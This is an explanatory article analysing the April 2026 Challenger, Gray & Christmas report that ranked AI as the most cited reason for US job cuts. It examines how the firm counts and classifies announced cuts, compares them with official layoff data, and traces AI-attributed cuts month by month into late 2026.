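# The April 2026 Challenger report that named AI the most cited reason for US job cuts

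## What the April 2026 report said

On 7 May 2026 the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas said in its *Challenger Report* (2026) that US employers had announced 83,387 job cuts in April and had given artificial intelligence as the reason for 21,490 of them, or 26%. AI was the most cited reason for the second month in a row. Each month the firm collects employers' announcements of planned job cuts and adds up the jobs by the reason the employer stated, so the count can include jobs that have not yet been cut.

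### The firm and its count

Outplacement is career coaching, résumé help and interview practice that employers buy for people they are dismissing. Challenger, Gray & Christmas dates its founding to 1966 and describes itself as the first firm of its kind in the United States. Its founder, James E. Challenger, was a lawyer who had lost his own job in 1961 for taking time off, according to the obituary the company published, *James E. Challenger, Founder of Outplacement* (2019). By the time he died, the company had 27 offices and more than 300 employees and was helping over 10,000 job seekers a year. Andy Challenger, its chief revenue officer, now provides the commentary in the monthly report.

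The count has two starting dates. The historical table that the firm reprints in reports such as Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) begins in 1989, with 111,285 cuts, while the obituary gives 1993 as the year the report was founded. Both are probably right. In Fox Business' *Challenger Thrives in Challenging Economy*, the founder's son John Challenger recalled how the firm became a source of economic data in January 1993, when Sears had just announced 50,000 layoffs and IBM was about to begin the first in its history. Reporters wanted a figure for their stories and could not find one, so they called the firm, which had been tracking layoff announcements for years because its business depended on them. The earliest rows call for some caution, because the 1992 entry has an asterisk and is exactly 500,000, with the third and fourth quarters one job apart, which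 looks more like an estimate than a count. Comparisons with 2009 or 2020 do not depend on that entry.

The firm makes money from layoffs, so it has an obvious interest in being quoted about them. John Challenger objected to the suggestion that bad times for workers are good times for him, comparing it to saying that a hospital is glad of more patients. The firm still has that interest, but unless AI makes a better headline, it is hard to see why the interest would lead the firm to attribute cuts to AI rather than to closings.

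People well beyond the firm's clients use the count. CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges, lists it in an economic calendar for traders. Local television stations report it too. FOX 10 Phoenix reported the April total in *April job cuts up nearly 40%* (2026) on the afternoon it was released. Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller cited the January count of 108,000 cuts in a February speech, *Labor Market Data* (2026), as one of several reasons to doubt a strong official jobs report. He called the count "a less scientific survey of layoff announcements" and still treated the government's data as the gold standard. Members of Congress use the AI figure. The Office of Rep. Foushee's *Congressional Report into AI's Impact on American Jobs* (2025) lists as its first takeaway that 54,694 jobs had been lost to AI-related reductions in 2025. That number comes from the firm's count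 of announced cuts, which the report presents as jobs already lost.

### Where AI ranked

April's 83,387 cuts were 38% more than March's 60,620 and 21% fewer than the 105,441 in April 2025. The firm called the total the third highest since 2009, which is true only in comparison with other Aprils, since there were 108,435 cuts in January 2026. Technology companies made 33,361 of the April cuts.

The April release names only the leading reasons. Figures for the others can be calculated by subtraction, using the running totals in the May tables and in the March edition of Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026). The results add up to exactly 83,387.

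| Stated reason | March 2026 | April 2026 | Share of April | January to April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 15,341 | 21,490 | 26% | 49,135 |
| Closings | 13,931 | 14,782 | 18% | 52,187 |
| Cost-cutting | 6,514 | 12,912 | 15% | 28,894 |
| Voluntary severance or buyouts | 361 | 9,295 | 11% | 9,656 |
| Market and economic conditions | 6,597 | 7,955 | 10% | 53,058 |
| Restructuring | 8,726 | 4,391 | 5% | 42,307 |
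| Downturn in demand | 1,523 | 3,518 | 4% | 8,220 |
| Loss of a contract | 401 | 2,667 | 3% | 34,484 |
| All other reasons | 7,226 | 6,377 | 8% | 22,808 |
| Total | 60,620 | 83,387 | 100% | 300,749 |

AI was the most cited reason for job cuts in April but ranked third for January through April, with 49,135 cuts, 16% of the total. Market and economic conditions accounted for 53,058 and closings for 52,187. AI ranked lower for the year because employers cited it for only 12,304 of the 156,742 cuts they announced in January and February, about 8%. Three quarters of the AI-attributed cuts so far in 2026 came in March and April. AI had ranked fifth for the year at the end of March, and in April it passed restructuring and lost contracts.

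Employers announced 22,767 more cuts in April than in March, and AI accounts for only 6,149 of the difference, roughly in line with the share it already had. Cost-cutting added slightly more. The largest addition came from voluntary severance and buyouts, which rose from 361 to 9,295. The firm does not break down reasons by industry, but cuts by government bodies rose from 1,127 to 9,149 between the same two months, and cuts in the District of Columbia rose from 410 to 8,768. Most of the buyouts were therefore probably offers to government employees. If so, well over a third of the rise was unrelated to the technology industry or, as far as anyone stated, to AI.

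### The fall of 50% and the federal cuts of 2025

Employers announced 300,749 job cuts in the first four months of 2026, according to the April report, down 50% from 602,493 in the same months of 2025. Nearly all of that fall reflects one unusual event in 2025, so it is weak evidence against the idea that AI is costing jobs on a large scale.

In early 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, known as DOGE, set about shrinking the federal workforce. By the end of that April the firm had counted 282,227 government cuts and attributed 281,452 of them to DOGE, as it reported in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *April 2025 Job Cuts Plunge, But DOGE Drives 2025 Layoffs* (2025). In the same months of 2026, federal, state and local government together announced 11,419. Taking government out of both years gives a fairer comparison:

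- 2025: 602,493 − 282,227 = 320,266
- 2026: 300,749 − 11,419 = 289,330

The decline shrinks from 50% to about 10%. CME Group did the same calculation for its calendar and concluded that the underlying pace of cuts was similar in the two years.

The 10% figure may slightly overstate the fall. Leaving out the government sector does not remove every cut linked to DOGE, because non-profits and educational organizations also cut staff when they lost federal money. The firm counted 6,945 of these cuts under a separate heading for downstream effects. Removing all cuts filed under either DOGE heading leaves 312,376 for the first four months of 2025 and 299,923 for the same months of 2026, a fall of 4%. The 2026 figure was also about 7% lower than in the same months of 2024, before DOGE existed.

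DOGE explains almost none of the 21% fall in announced job cuts between April 2025 and April 2026, because the federal cuts had mostly come before April 2025. Government bodies announced 216,915 cuts in March 2025 and only 2,782 in April 2025. Excluding government cuts from both months makes the fall steeper, at 28% (from 102,659 to 74,238), because government bodies announced more cuts in April 2026 than in April 2025.

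Federal dismissals linked to DOGE raised the total number of job cuts in 2025 and so lowered AI's share, but only slightly. Employers cited AI for 54,836 cuts that year, which the firm gives as 5% of the total. Without the 290,117 cuts that the firm had attributed to DOGE and its downstream effects by April 2025, AI's share would have been about 6%. The share rose to 16% in early 2026 almost entirely because employers cited AI for more cuts.

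The 2025 federal cuts have distorted year-on-year comparisons all year. The latest *Challenger Report* (Colleen Madden Blumenfeld, 2026), published on 3 December, put total job cuts through November at 692,510, down 41% from the same period in 2025, when the federal cuts were included.

### Hiring plans and the other pressures on employers

The firm also counts hiring announcements. In April, employers announced plans to hire 10,049 people, 69% fewer than in March and 38% fewer than in April 2025. (The CME calendar lists a 2.5% rise on the year, but that is the change from April 2024.) Government bodies planned the most hires, with 2,350, followed by technology companies with 1,980 and food companies with 1,348. Planned hires for the year to date totaled 60,936, down 13%.

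The data do not support blaming AI for April's sharp fall in hiring plans. March's total was high partly because just over a fifth of its 32,826 planned hires were seasonal summer jobs. Without those jobs, April was still 61% lower, so seasonal hiring explains only part of the fall. But employers usually announce few hires in April. In 2025 they announced nearly four fifths of the year's planned hires in September and October. Andy Challenger predicted in the April release that hiring plans would remain muted, but they nearly doubled in May. By the end of November, Blumenfeld reported, they were up 36% for the year.

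The firm also saw several pressures on employers besides AI. Andy Challenger said tariffs, the war in Iran, automation and changing consumer habits were all likely to lead to job cuts at makers of industrial goods, which had announced 7,799 cuts by the end of April. He expected a number of factors to hurt summer travel, and a month earlier the firm had warned that the war would put pressure on airlines and shipping companies. In pharmaceuticals, where cuts had risen to 7,440 from 1,238 a year before, he named expiring patents as the usual cause of layoffs and new technology, competition and regulation as additional pressures. Chemical companies had cited AI more than any other reason for their 4,975 cuts, but he said foreign competition was also a factor.

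These remarks are hard to reconcile with the table of reasons. Employers cited tariffs for 37 cuts in April 2026, down from 1,350 in April 2025, and the table has no line for the war. Tariffs and the war may have caused almost no job cuts by then, but it seems likelier that employers whose costs had risen or whose orders had fallen cited economic conditions or cost-cutting instead. The reasons add up exactly to the total, so each cut is counted once, under a single reason, however many causes it had. A chemical plant that lost business to foreign rivals and also bought AI software can therefore have all of its cuts counted under AI.

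Employers gave AI as their reason for 21,490 planned job cuts, but that figure would be the same however much of the work AI had taken over. Software may now do all the work of the people who are leaving, or only some of their tasks, with colleagues picking up the rest. It may also do none of them, if the employer cut payroll to pay for AI. Andy Challenger leaned towards this last reading when he said that AI was taking the money for the roles whether or not it was replacing the jobs. An employer might also have made the same cuts anyway and cited AI because it sounds better to investors than weak sales.

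## What an announced job cut is

An announced job cut is a plan, and it does not always lead to someone losing a job. CME Group warns in its calendar that a cut can remove a vacant or planned post instead of a worker, that employers may spread cuts over weeks or months, and that some cuts never happen. An employer can also meet its target through attrition, by not replacing people who leave. Announced cuts are easily misreported as completed layoffs. Morris (2026), in *Layoffs last month marked the worst January since 2009*, wrote that employers "laid off 108,435 people last month", although that was the number of cuts they had announced.

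### Layoffs, legal notices, claims and net losses

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) gives the official count of layoffs. It is a monthly release based on a survey of about 21,000 workplaces known as JOLTS. Its "layoffs and discharges" category covers people whom employers removed from the payroll during the month, including those fired for misconduct or poor work, seasonal workers whose jobs ended, and workers suspended without pay for more than a week. It excludes people who quit or retired, so it would miss most workers who accept a buyout.

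The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act also requires employers with at least 100 employees to give workers 60 days' written notice of a large layoff. According to *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss* (Krolikowski and Lunsford, 2022), this applies when an employer closes a site and at least 50 full-time workers lose their jobs, or when it lays off 500 or more at a site that stays open. It also applies to layoffs of 50 to 499 people if they make up at least a third of the workforce. The notice must give the site's address, the expected date of the first departure and the number of workers affected. A company can therefore tell investors that it will cut 5,000 jobs over two years, and be included in Challenger's count, well before it has to file a WARN notice. Employers don't have to carry out the layoffs in a notice either.

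Workers, not employers, file unemployment claims. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026) defines an initial claim as a request by an unemployed person, after separating from an employer, for the state to decide whether they qualify for benefits. Many people who lose their jobs never file, and Krolikowski and Lunsford point out that the share who file changes over the business cycle.

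None of these figures is a net loss of jobs, because they all leave out hiring. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, employers hired 5,116,000 people in April 2026, while 4,978,000 left or lost their jobs. Payrolls therefore grew by about 138,000 in a month with 1.7 million layoffs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) raises the same objection to adding up AI layoffs. Subtracting the firm's own count of hiring plans would still give a loss of 73,338 jobs for April, even though employment rose. This is because the 10,049 hires that employers announced were only 0.2% of actual hires, whereas announced cuts were equal to about 5% of actual layoffs.

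### The counting rules

Descriptions of the firm's sources conflict. CME Group describes the count as "based on mass layoff data from state departments of labor", which would mean WARN notices. O'Reilly's *Corporate Layoff Announcements*, a chapter of a handbook on economic indicators, describes it as a count of layoffs announced by public companies. Both descriptions are incomplete, because the firm also counts cuts by government bodies and cuts much too small for a WARN notice. For example, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) includes 12 nursing posts eliminated by Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, and cites a union's press release and a news article as its sources for them.

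The totals do not match either. Krolikowski and Lunsford found that WARN notices covered about 270,000 workers a year from 2014 to 2019, in states with almost 85% of the country's unemployment claims. That suggests roughly 320,000 a year nationally. The firm's table gives an average of 526,000 announced cuts a year over the same period. WARN notices may well be one of its sources, but they could not have supplied the whole count. The firm does not list its sources in the July report, and its notes refer only to what an employer stated in the "announcement". It most likely counts any cut that someone has made public, whether in a press release, a company filing, a state notice or a news story.

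For plans that cover several years or give a range, the firm records "the announced figure". It therefore counts a three-year program in a single month's total. The firm does not say which end of a range it uses.

The count also includes staff reductions made through voluntary departures. Buyouts have their own line in the table of reasons, and early-retirement offers presumably belong there too.

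The firm assigns each cut to the place where the layoff will happen or to the employer's headquarters, depending on the announcement, so its state totals are a poor guide to where people lose work. For the first seven months of 2025, it recorded 292,586 cuts in the District of Columbia, almost the same as the 292,294 it recorded for government bodies nationwide, even though most federal employees work outside Washington.

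Cuts that employers later cancel stay in the total. In September 2025 the firm found 5,656 federal layoffs that eight agencies had rescinded or were trying to reverse by rehiring people. It added these to hiring plans and did not subtract them from cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report September 2025* (2025). A worker whose agency withdrew the dismissal could be counted as both a job cut and a planned hire. The firm does not revise earlier figures, according to O'Reilly's handbook, and April's total was still 83,387 in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026).

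### April's cuts beside the official figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary estimate for April 2026 was 1,692,000 layoffs and discharges. The Department of Labor counted 831,000 initial unemployment claims in the four weeks to 25 April. The percentages below compare only the sizes of these totals, because many announced cuts had not yet led to a layoff or a claim.

| Official measure | Number | Announced cuts as a percentage | AI-attributed cuts as a percentage |
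|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs and discharges, April | 1,692,000 | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| Layoffs and discharges, January to April | 6,950,000 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Initial claims, four weeks to 25 April | 831,000 | 10.0% | 2.6% |

There were about 79 layoffs in April for every job cut attributed to AI. The bureau's routine revision to March's layoffs added 17,000, not much less than the number of cuts attributed to AI in April.

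The announced count is so much smaller mainly because most layoffs never make the news. About 80% of private-sector layoffs in April took place at workplaces with fewer than 250 employees, and half at workplaces with fewer than 50. Some of these workplaces belong to large companies, since the survey classifies each site separately, but small businesses usually don't issue a press release when they let a few people go. The official figure also includes firings and the end of seasonal jobs, which employers rarely announce as job cuts. The delay between announcements and layoffs explains less of the gap, because cuts announced in earlier months should be taking effect as new ones are announced, and the ratio is about the same over four months as over one.

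The gap is probably narrower in technology. Technology companies announced 33,361 cuts in April, while the bureau estimated 60,000 layoffs in the information sector, which includes software and media companies. The categories differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that announcements cover a far larger share of layoffs in industries with large, closely watched employers.

The true share of layoffs caused by AI could be higher than 1.3%, since small employers may have replaced workers with software without telling anyone. It could also be lower, because some of the 21,490 announced cuts may never happen or may have had little to do with AI.

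### Do announcements predict layoffs?

If employers generally do what they announce, layoffs should rise after announced cuts do. The historical evidence for this is fairly good. *Challenger Layoffs Back Down* (Moeller, 2006) reported an 83% inverse correlation over the previous ten years between announced cuts and the change in payroll employment, both measured over three months, so job growth usually weakened when announcements rose.

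Econbrowser's *Layoff Announcements* (2026), a post on an economics blog, reports a more direct test. It compares the firm's quarterly figures, adjusted for seasonal patterns, with JOLTS layoffs, leaving out the pandemic. The post uses a Granger causality test, which checks whether past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past can do. Despite its name, the test does not establish cause. Past announcements did help predict layoffs, and the result was significant at the 1% level, but the post does not report how much they helped. JOLTS began only in December 2000, so the 2008–09 recession, when announcements and layoffs both surged, may account for much of the result.

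The Econbrowser post responded to the January 2026 figures and predicted that layoffs would rise. Employers announced 108,435 job cuts that month, 118% more than in January 2025 and the most for any January since 2009. Bloomberg Law's *US Companies Announce Most Job Cuts for a January Since 2009* (2026) referred back to "the depths of the Great Recession".

Official layoffs rose from 1,660,000 in January to 1,714,000 in February and 1,884,000 in March, then fell to 1,692,000 in April. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put them at 1.7 million in May and, in its release for June, at 1.8 million. The March figure was only 4% above that of April 2025. The increase from January to March was about twice the number of cuts announced in January, so those announcements could explain at most about half of it, even if employers had carried out every cut by March. Weekly unemployment claims reached 230,000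 at the end of January, dropped to 208,000 two weeks later and stood at 190,000 in late April, the lowest in a year.

The comparison with 2009 was weak because January 2009 had 241,749 announced cuts, more than twice as many as January 2026. Two employers made up 42% of the January 2026 total. Blumenfeld attributed 30,000 cuts to UPS, which had ended its business with Amazon, and 16,000 to Amazon itself. Employers had announced more cuts in several months of 2025 than in January 2026, so the record applied only to Januaries. Cuts in the first quarter of 2026 totaled 217,362, which was 5% above the average first quarter since 1989 and 38% of the total for the first quarter of 2009.

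October 2025 had been a similar false alarm. Employers announced 153,074 cuts, the most in any October since 2003, and Econofact's *Fact Check* (2025) found that this was still true after adjusting for growth in the labor force. (Econofact also wrongly called it the largest month since late 2008; March 2025 had 275,240.) But unemployment claims fell from an average of about 227,000 a week in the four weeks to 25 October to about 207,000 in the four weeks to 24 January. Severance pay may have delayed some claims, but a wave of layoffs should have shown up in the data within three months.

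Pantheon Macroeconomics (2025), a forecasting firm, concluded in November that the link between announcements and actual layoffs had loosened. Yosif (2026), in *A Lesson in Layoffs and Layoff Announcements*, found that since early 2022 announced layoffs had risen 274% while the number of people seeking unemployment benefits had fallen 51%. His starting point exaggerates the contrast, because Challenger had counted fewer cuts in 2021 than in any year since 1990, and because he compared annual averages, so the claims figure for early 2022 probably still included many from the pandemic. But the two measures did diverge, and Yosif's explanation, that announcements come disproportionately from very large companies, fits January well.

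A data series can help predict layoffs even if it covers few of them. Krolikowski and Lunsford estimate that WARN notices cover only about 1.5% of private-sector layoffs, but they found that increases in notices were followed by increases in unemployment claims and unemployment, most clearly over the next two months. Including notices also improved forecasts of the unemployment rate. Crane, Green and colleagues (2024) found signs that listed companies' layoff reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which sometimes precede their WARN notices, also have predictive value. Pantheon considers WARN notices a better leading indicator than Challenger's count. This is probably because a notice gives a site and a date, while an announcement may cover three years and no particular workplace.

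### The case for using the count

The April count came out on 7 May, before the official layoffs estimate on 2 June, though unemployment claims are just as prompt and come out every week. The count's more distinctive advantage is that it starts from public statements by employers, which anyone can look up. It also has a long record, and users do not have to worry about later revisions.

These merits made the count useful when the federal jobs report was missing. The Economic Policy Institute's *Without today’s jobs report, next-best data indicate a weakening labor market* used it as one of its substitutes, while calling the substitutes "clearly inferior". The lack of revisions is also a drawback, because job cuts that are announced and later abandoned still count in full. The monthly figures are not seasonally adjusted, so comparing one month with the next can mislead.

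The Challenger count has a category for layoffs that employers attribute to AI, which neither JOLTS nor the claims data include. But the AI figure is smaller than the total, so a single employer can move it even more. Blumenfeld reported that chemical manufacturers announced 4,701 cuts in January, mainly because of one announcement by Dow, which cited AI and automation. Employers attributed 7,624 cuts to AI that month, so Dow alone may have accounted for more than half of them.

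## How a cut comes to be labelled AI

Dow cited both AI and automation for the cuts it announced in January 2026. Challenger, Gray & Christmas has a separate heading for each, and it almost certainly put Dow's cuts under AI. *Layoffs Plunge 55% to 48,307 in February; Hiring Plans Down 56% YTD* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) lists 1,353 automation cuts for the year through February, all from February. AI was the reason chemical companies had cited most by the end of April, and nearly all of their cuts dated from January. When an employer names AI alongside another reason, the firm seems to choose AI.

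### One heading for each cut

The firm counts each cut once, under the reason the employer gave. Its figures therefore record employers' explanations and do not independently measure what caused each cut, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out.

The firm adds headings as those explanations change. *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, 2026) lists 28 headings for 2025, including DOGE, tariffs, COVID-19 and the end of a tax credit for electric vehicles. AI has had its own heading only since 2023. If employers blamed AI for any cuts before then, the firm must have filed them under another heading, so its figures cannot show when such cuts began. By the end of 2025 the firm had listed 71,825 cuts under AI. Employers announced 54,836 of these in 2025 and 12,742 in 2024, according to the Indian newspaper Eastern Mirror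 (2026). That leaves 4,247 for 2023.

Most cuts are probably easy to classify, since a retailer that shuts its stores will usually say so. The difficult cases involve five overlapping headings.

| Heading | When the firm uses it | Cuts in 2025 | Cuts, January to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | The employer names AI as a reason | 54,836 | 49,135 |
| Technological update (possibly AI) | The employer gives new technology as the main reason and alludes to AI, but does not tie AI directly to the cuts | 20,219 | 0 |
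| Technological update (automation) | The employer names new technology without alluding to AI | 0 | 1,353 |
| Restructuring | The employer is reorganizing, for example by merging departments or removing a layer of managers | 133,611 | 42,307 |
| Cost-cutting | The employer wants to spend less | 81,392 | 28,894 |

Only the "possibly AI" description is the firm's own rule. The other descriptions are inferred from the headings' names and how the firm has used them.

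The headings overlap because AI is a technology, restructuring is a way of organizing the cuts, and cost-cutting is an aim. Suppose an insurer buys software that processes claims, merges two claims departments and saves $20 million a year. All three headings would fit, and Challenger's choice would depend on which of these facts the insurer announced.

### Visa and Montefiore

The firm discussed Visa's job cuts in its July 2026 report. Visa had announced that it would cut 7% of its workforce in an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work. The firm considered this a straightforward case and filed the cuts under AI.

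The other case was Montefiore's 12 posts for utilization review nurses, who check whether a patient's treatment is medically necessary, usually so that an insurer will pay for it. Montefiore had adopted software from Datavant, a company that advertises AI tools on its website, but had not made clear which product it was using. The nurses' union filed a grievance and said in a press release that the hospital was replacing people with AI. Hospital leaders called that misleading. The firm filed the 12 posts under "possibly AI".

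Challenger followed its usual method in counting Visa's cuts under AI but not Montefiore's, because Visa named AI and the hospital did not. The AI heading therefore doesn't measure how many jobs software has taken over. Montefiore cut specific posts after adopting specific software, but its cuts were left out. Visa's were included because it said that AI would reshape work, which does not mean that software can already do the jobs of the people leaving.

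The Montefiore decision also shows that the firm sometimes looks beyond the employer's own words. Its rule for "possibly AI" requires the company to state that new technology was the main reason, but here the link to AI came from the union and the software company's marketing. Although this makes little difference for 12 posts, it means a cut can be put under a technology heading because someone other than the employer raised the subject.

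As of July, the firm had filed only one health care announcement under AI, for 39 jobs at a California telehealth company in October 2025. Health care employers had announced 34,426 cuts in the first seven months of 2026 alone. Andy Challenger did not expect AI to displace many health care workers, and the low number may mean that it hasn't displaced many. But hospitals may also be reluctant to mention AI. Montefiore's new union contract, for example, requires it to meet union leaders if it replaces workers with AI.

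### What merging the technology headings would do

Merging the technology headings to catch any AI cuts hidden by "possibly AI" would not change the AI totals for March and April 2026, because the firm filed no cuts under the other two headings in those months. Adding February's automation cuts would raise the AI total for January through April from 49,135 to 50,488, still third behind closings at 52,187.

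Combining AI and "possibly AI" has a larger effect on the 2025 figures. Together they account for 75,055 cuts, or 6% of the year's total instead of 5%, but AI would still have ranked sixth, behind cost-cutting at 81,392.

The merger greatly affects how fast AI-related cuts appear to have grown. By the end of July 2025, employers had explicitly blamed AI for 10,375 cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas had filed almost twice as many, 20,219, under technological updates, a heading that its *Challenger Report August 2025* (2025) described as covering automation and "possibly AI implementation". CBS News' *AI is leading to thousands of job losses, report finds* (2025) used the smaller number, while Fortune (2025) described the technological updates as including AI.

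| January to July | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 10,375 | 112,713 | 10.9 times |
| All technology headings | 30,594 | 114,078 | 3.7 times |

The second row probably includes some ordinary automation in both years, since the firm seems to have given automation its own heading only in 2026. But it is still the safer comparison, because employers changed how they talked about AI. In the last five months of 2025, they blamed AI for another 44,461 cuts, and the firm added none to "possibly AI". In the first seven months of 2026, the firm added only the 12 Montefiore posts to that category. Andy Challenger said in July that companies' messaging on AI had "swung from hedging to aggressively citing it".

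Part of the growth in AI-attributed cuts therefore probably came from companies naming AI where they would earlier have only hinted at it. This cannot explain all of the growth, because the combined figure for the technology headings still nearly quadrupled. But employers may also have started citing "AI" instead of "restructuring" or "cost-cutting", and combining the technology headings does not correct for that.

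### How the ranking depends on the headings

AI ranked first in April, but it might not have if the firm had grouped the reasons differently. The firm splits ordinary business reasons across several headings, and three of the broadest together accounted for more cuts than AI. In April employers cited market and economic conditions for 7,955 cuts, restructuring for 4,391 and cost-cutting for 12,912, a total of 25,258, compared with 21,490 for AI. In March the same three headings totalled 21,837, compared with 15,341 for AI.

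AI's rank depends on how the headings are grouped, and there is no obvious reason to put these three together. Their combined total therefore doesn't show that AI was really second. Market conditions, a downturn in demand and financial losses arguably belong together more naturally, since they all mean that business is bad, and combined they account for far fewer cuts than AI. Restructuring could just as easily be grouped with AI. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report June 2026* (2026), Andy Challenger described technology companies as "restructuring around" AI.

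| Heading or group | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 15,341 | 21,490 |
| Closings | 13,931 | 14,782 |
| Market conditions, demand downturn and financial loss | 8,205 | 12,659 |
| Market conditions, restructuring and cost-cutting | 21,837 | 25,258 |
| AI and restructuring | 24,067 | 25,881 |

So "the most cited reason" means the largest of the firm's own headings. That is a reasonable description of the table, but it doesn't mean that employers blamed AI more often than business conditions in general.

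The ranking also depends on how the firm classifies individual announcements. In March, AI was only 1,410 cuts ahead of closings, so moving 706 cuts from AI to closings would have reversed the order. In April the lead was 6,708, and reversing the order would have taken 3,355 cuts, still well within what one large company can announce at once.

One company's cuts may have determined the ranking of reasons in March. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *March 2026 Challenger Report* (2026), the technology industry's 18,720 cuts that month came primarily from a workforce reduction disclosed in Dell's annual filing. If "primarily" means more than half, Dell accounted for at least 9,361 cuts. Apart from AI, the only heading with that many cuts in March was closings, an unlikely label for a general reduction in a computer maker's headcount. Unless Challenger divided Dell's cuts between headings,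 it probably filed them under AI. If it had filed them under restructuring instead, restructuring would have ranked first and AI no higher than fifth, and April would have been AI's first month in the lead.

### Errors in both directions

The AI heading overcounts cuts when AI was only one of several motives. Andy Challenger often mentions the other motives himself. In the report for December 2025, he mentioned years of over-hiring at technology companies. In the February report, he said those companies also faced regulatory concerns, slower growth in digital advertising, and higher labor and funding costs. In the March report, he said AI was affecting banks, but they were also cutting costs in the traditional way.

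The firm has no good way to divide a cut with more than one cause. If a company dismisses 1,000 people because sales are weak and software can handle some of the work, even the company may not know how many of them it would have kept if sales had been better.

The Dow case suggests that the AI figure can also include cuts due to ordinary automation. This may have become more common during 2026. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger said of the November figures that consumer goods makers and insurers were now linking "AI and automation" to long-term plans. Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods maker, announced that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN reported that the company would do this through automation, which in a factory or warehouse may mean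 robots and conveyor belts as much as AI. If Andy Challenger's firm treated these cuts as it seems to have treated Dow's, it counted all of them as AI.

The AI count is too low when employers cut jobs because of AI but don't say so in the announcement. If Visa had described its cuts only as an efficiency push, Challenger would presumably have filed them under cost-cutting or restructuring. Cuts caused by AI can also be counted as closings, because Challenger uses that heading for departments as well as stores. A company that shuts its translation department after switching to software could truthfully announce a closing.

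AI can also lead to job cuts at a company that does not use it. If a bank's chatbot takes over calls that a call center used to answer, the call center loses the bank's business and may lay off staff. It would truthfully give the lost contract as the reason. Employers cited lost contracts for 34,484 cuts in the first four months of 2026. UPS's loss of Amazon's business probably accounts for most of these, and the table doesn't show whether AI caused any of the rest.

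In May, Andy Challenger said he took a rise in cuts from mergers and bankruptcies as a sign that companies were repositioning for "an AI-driven economy". His firm still counted those cuts under mergers and bankruptcies rather than AI, as its method requires. He also expects companies to word their announcements more carefully as governments begin to regulate AI, which would make the AI figure less reliable.

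It is hard to say which error is larger. Employers gave a reason for all but 860 of April's cuts, so the uncertainty is almost entirely about whether those reasons are accurate. If AI was the true cause of every April cut listed under restructuring and cost-cutting, the AI figure would rise from 21,490 to 38,793, or 47% of the total. If most of the employers that named AI would have made the same cuts without it, the figure would fall to a few thousand. Neither extreme is likely, but the firm's table is consistent with any figure in between.

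The disappearance of "possibly AI" after July 2025 suggests that the error in the firm's figure has been changing in a way that makes AI-related cuts seem to grow faster than they did. A constant error would not distort the trend. If the firm always missed half of the cuts that AI caused, for example, a doubling in its figure would still mean the real number had doubled.

### The mistake in the running total

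The firm also made a mistake in simple arithmetic. The PDF of its March 2026 report gives 107,094 as the number of cuts that employers had attributed to AI since 2023. The firm's own figures add up to 99,470: 71,825 to the end of 2025 and 27,645 in the first quarter of 2026. The difference is 7,624, which is exactly the number of AI-attributed cuts in January, and the earlier reports show how the firm came to count January twice:

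- After January, the total was 71,825 + 7,624 = 79,449, the number reported in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Transportation Sector Experienced Highest Number of Job Cuts in January* (2026). This was correct.
- After February, the firm gave 91,753, which is 79,449 + 12,304. But 12,304 was the total for January and February together, so it already included January's 7,624. The correct total was 84,129.
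- After March, the firm added that month's 15,341 to the wrong total and got 107,094.

The web version of the March report has the correct number, and Search Engine Journal's *AI Leads All Reasons For U.S. Job Cuts In March, Report Says* (2026) used it. Neither version carries a correction notice, although the firm sometimes publishes one, as it did in January 2026 after comparing eleven months of 2025 with the whole of 2024. The totals in its later reports, such as 173,568 at the end of June, are consistent with the correct number. The mistake affected only the running total since 2023, not the figures for April or the year to date.

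The total is a count of jobs, but the firm's wording can make it look like a count of announcements. It wrote that AI "has now been cited in 99,470 job cut announcements", and Search Engine Journal likewise referred to 99,470 layoff announcements. A single announcement can cover thousands of jobs, so far fewer than 99,470 employers have blamed AI.

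## Whether two months in the lead made a trend

AI can be the top reason for job cuts two months in a row without being the top reason for the year or accounting for a rising number of cuts. In April, AI led for the second month in a row and its count had risen since February, but it ranked only third for the year to date. With the May figures included, AI led both the month and the year, and its count was still rising. By November it was second for the month and had probably lost the lead for the year. Whether AI-attributed cuts are still rising depends on which months are compared.

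### The monthly figures

Employers rarely cited AI as a reason for job cuts before the autumn of 2025. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* (2025), they had cited it for 17,375 cuts by the end of September, including 7,000 that month. The total had been 10,375 at the end of July, so they cited it for none in August.

| Month | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI's share |
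|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 0 | 85,979 | 0% |
| September 2025 | 7,000 | 54,064 | 13% |
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20% |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 71,321 | 9% |
| December 2025 | 142 | 35,553 | 0.4% |
| January 2026 | 7,624 | 108,435 | 7% |
| February 2026 | 4,680 | 48,307 | 10% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April 2026 | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
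| June 2026 | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July 2026 | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August 2026 | 3,462 | 52,881 | 7% |
| September 2026 | 3,961 | 43,281 | 9% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

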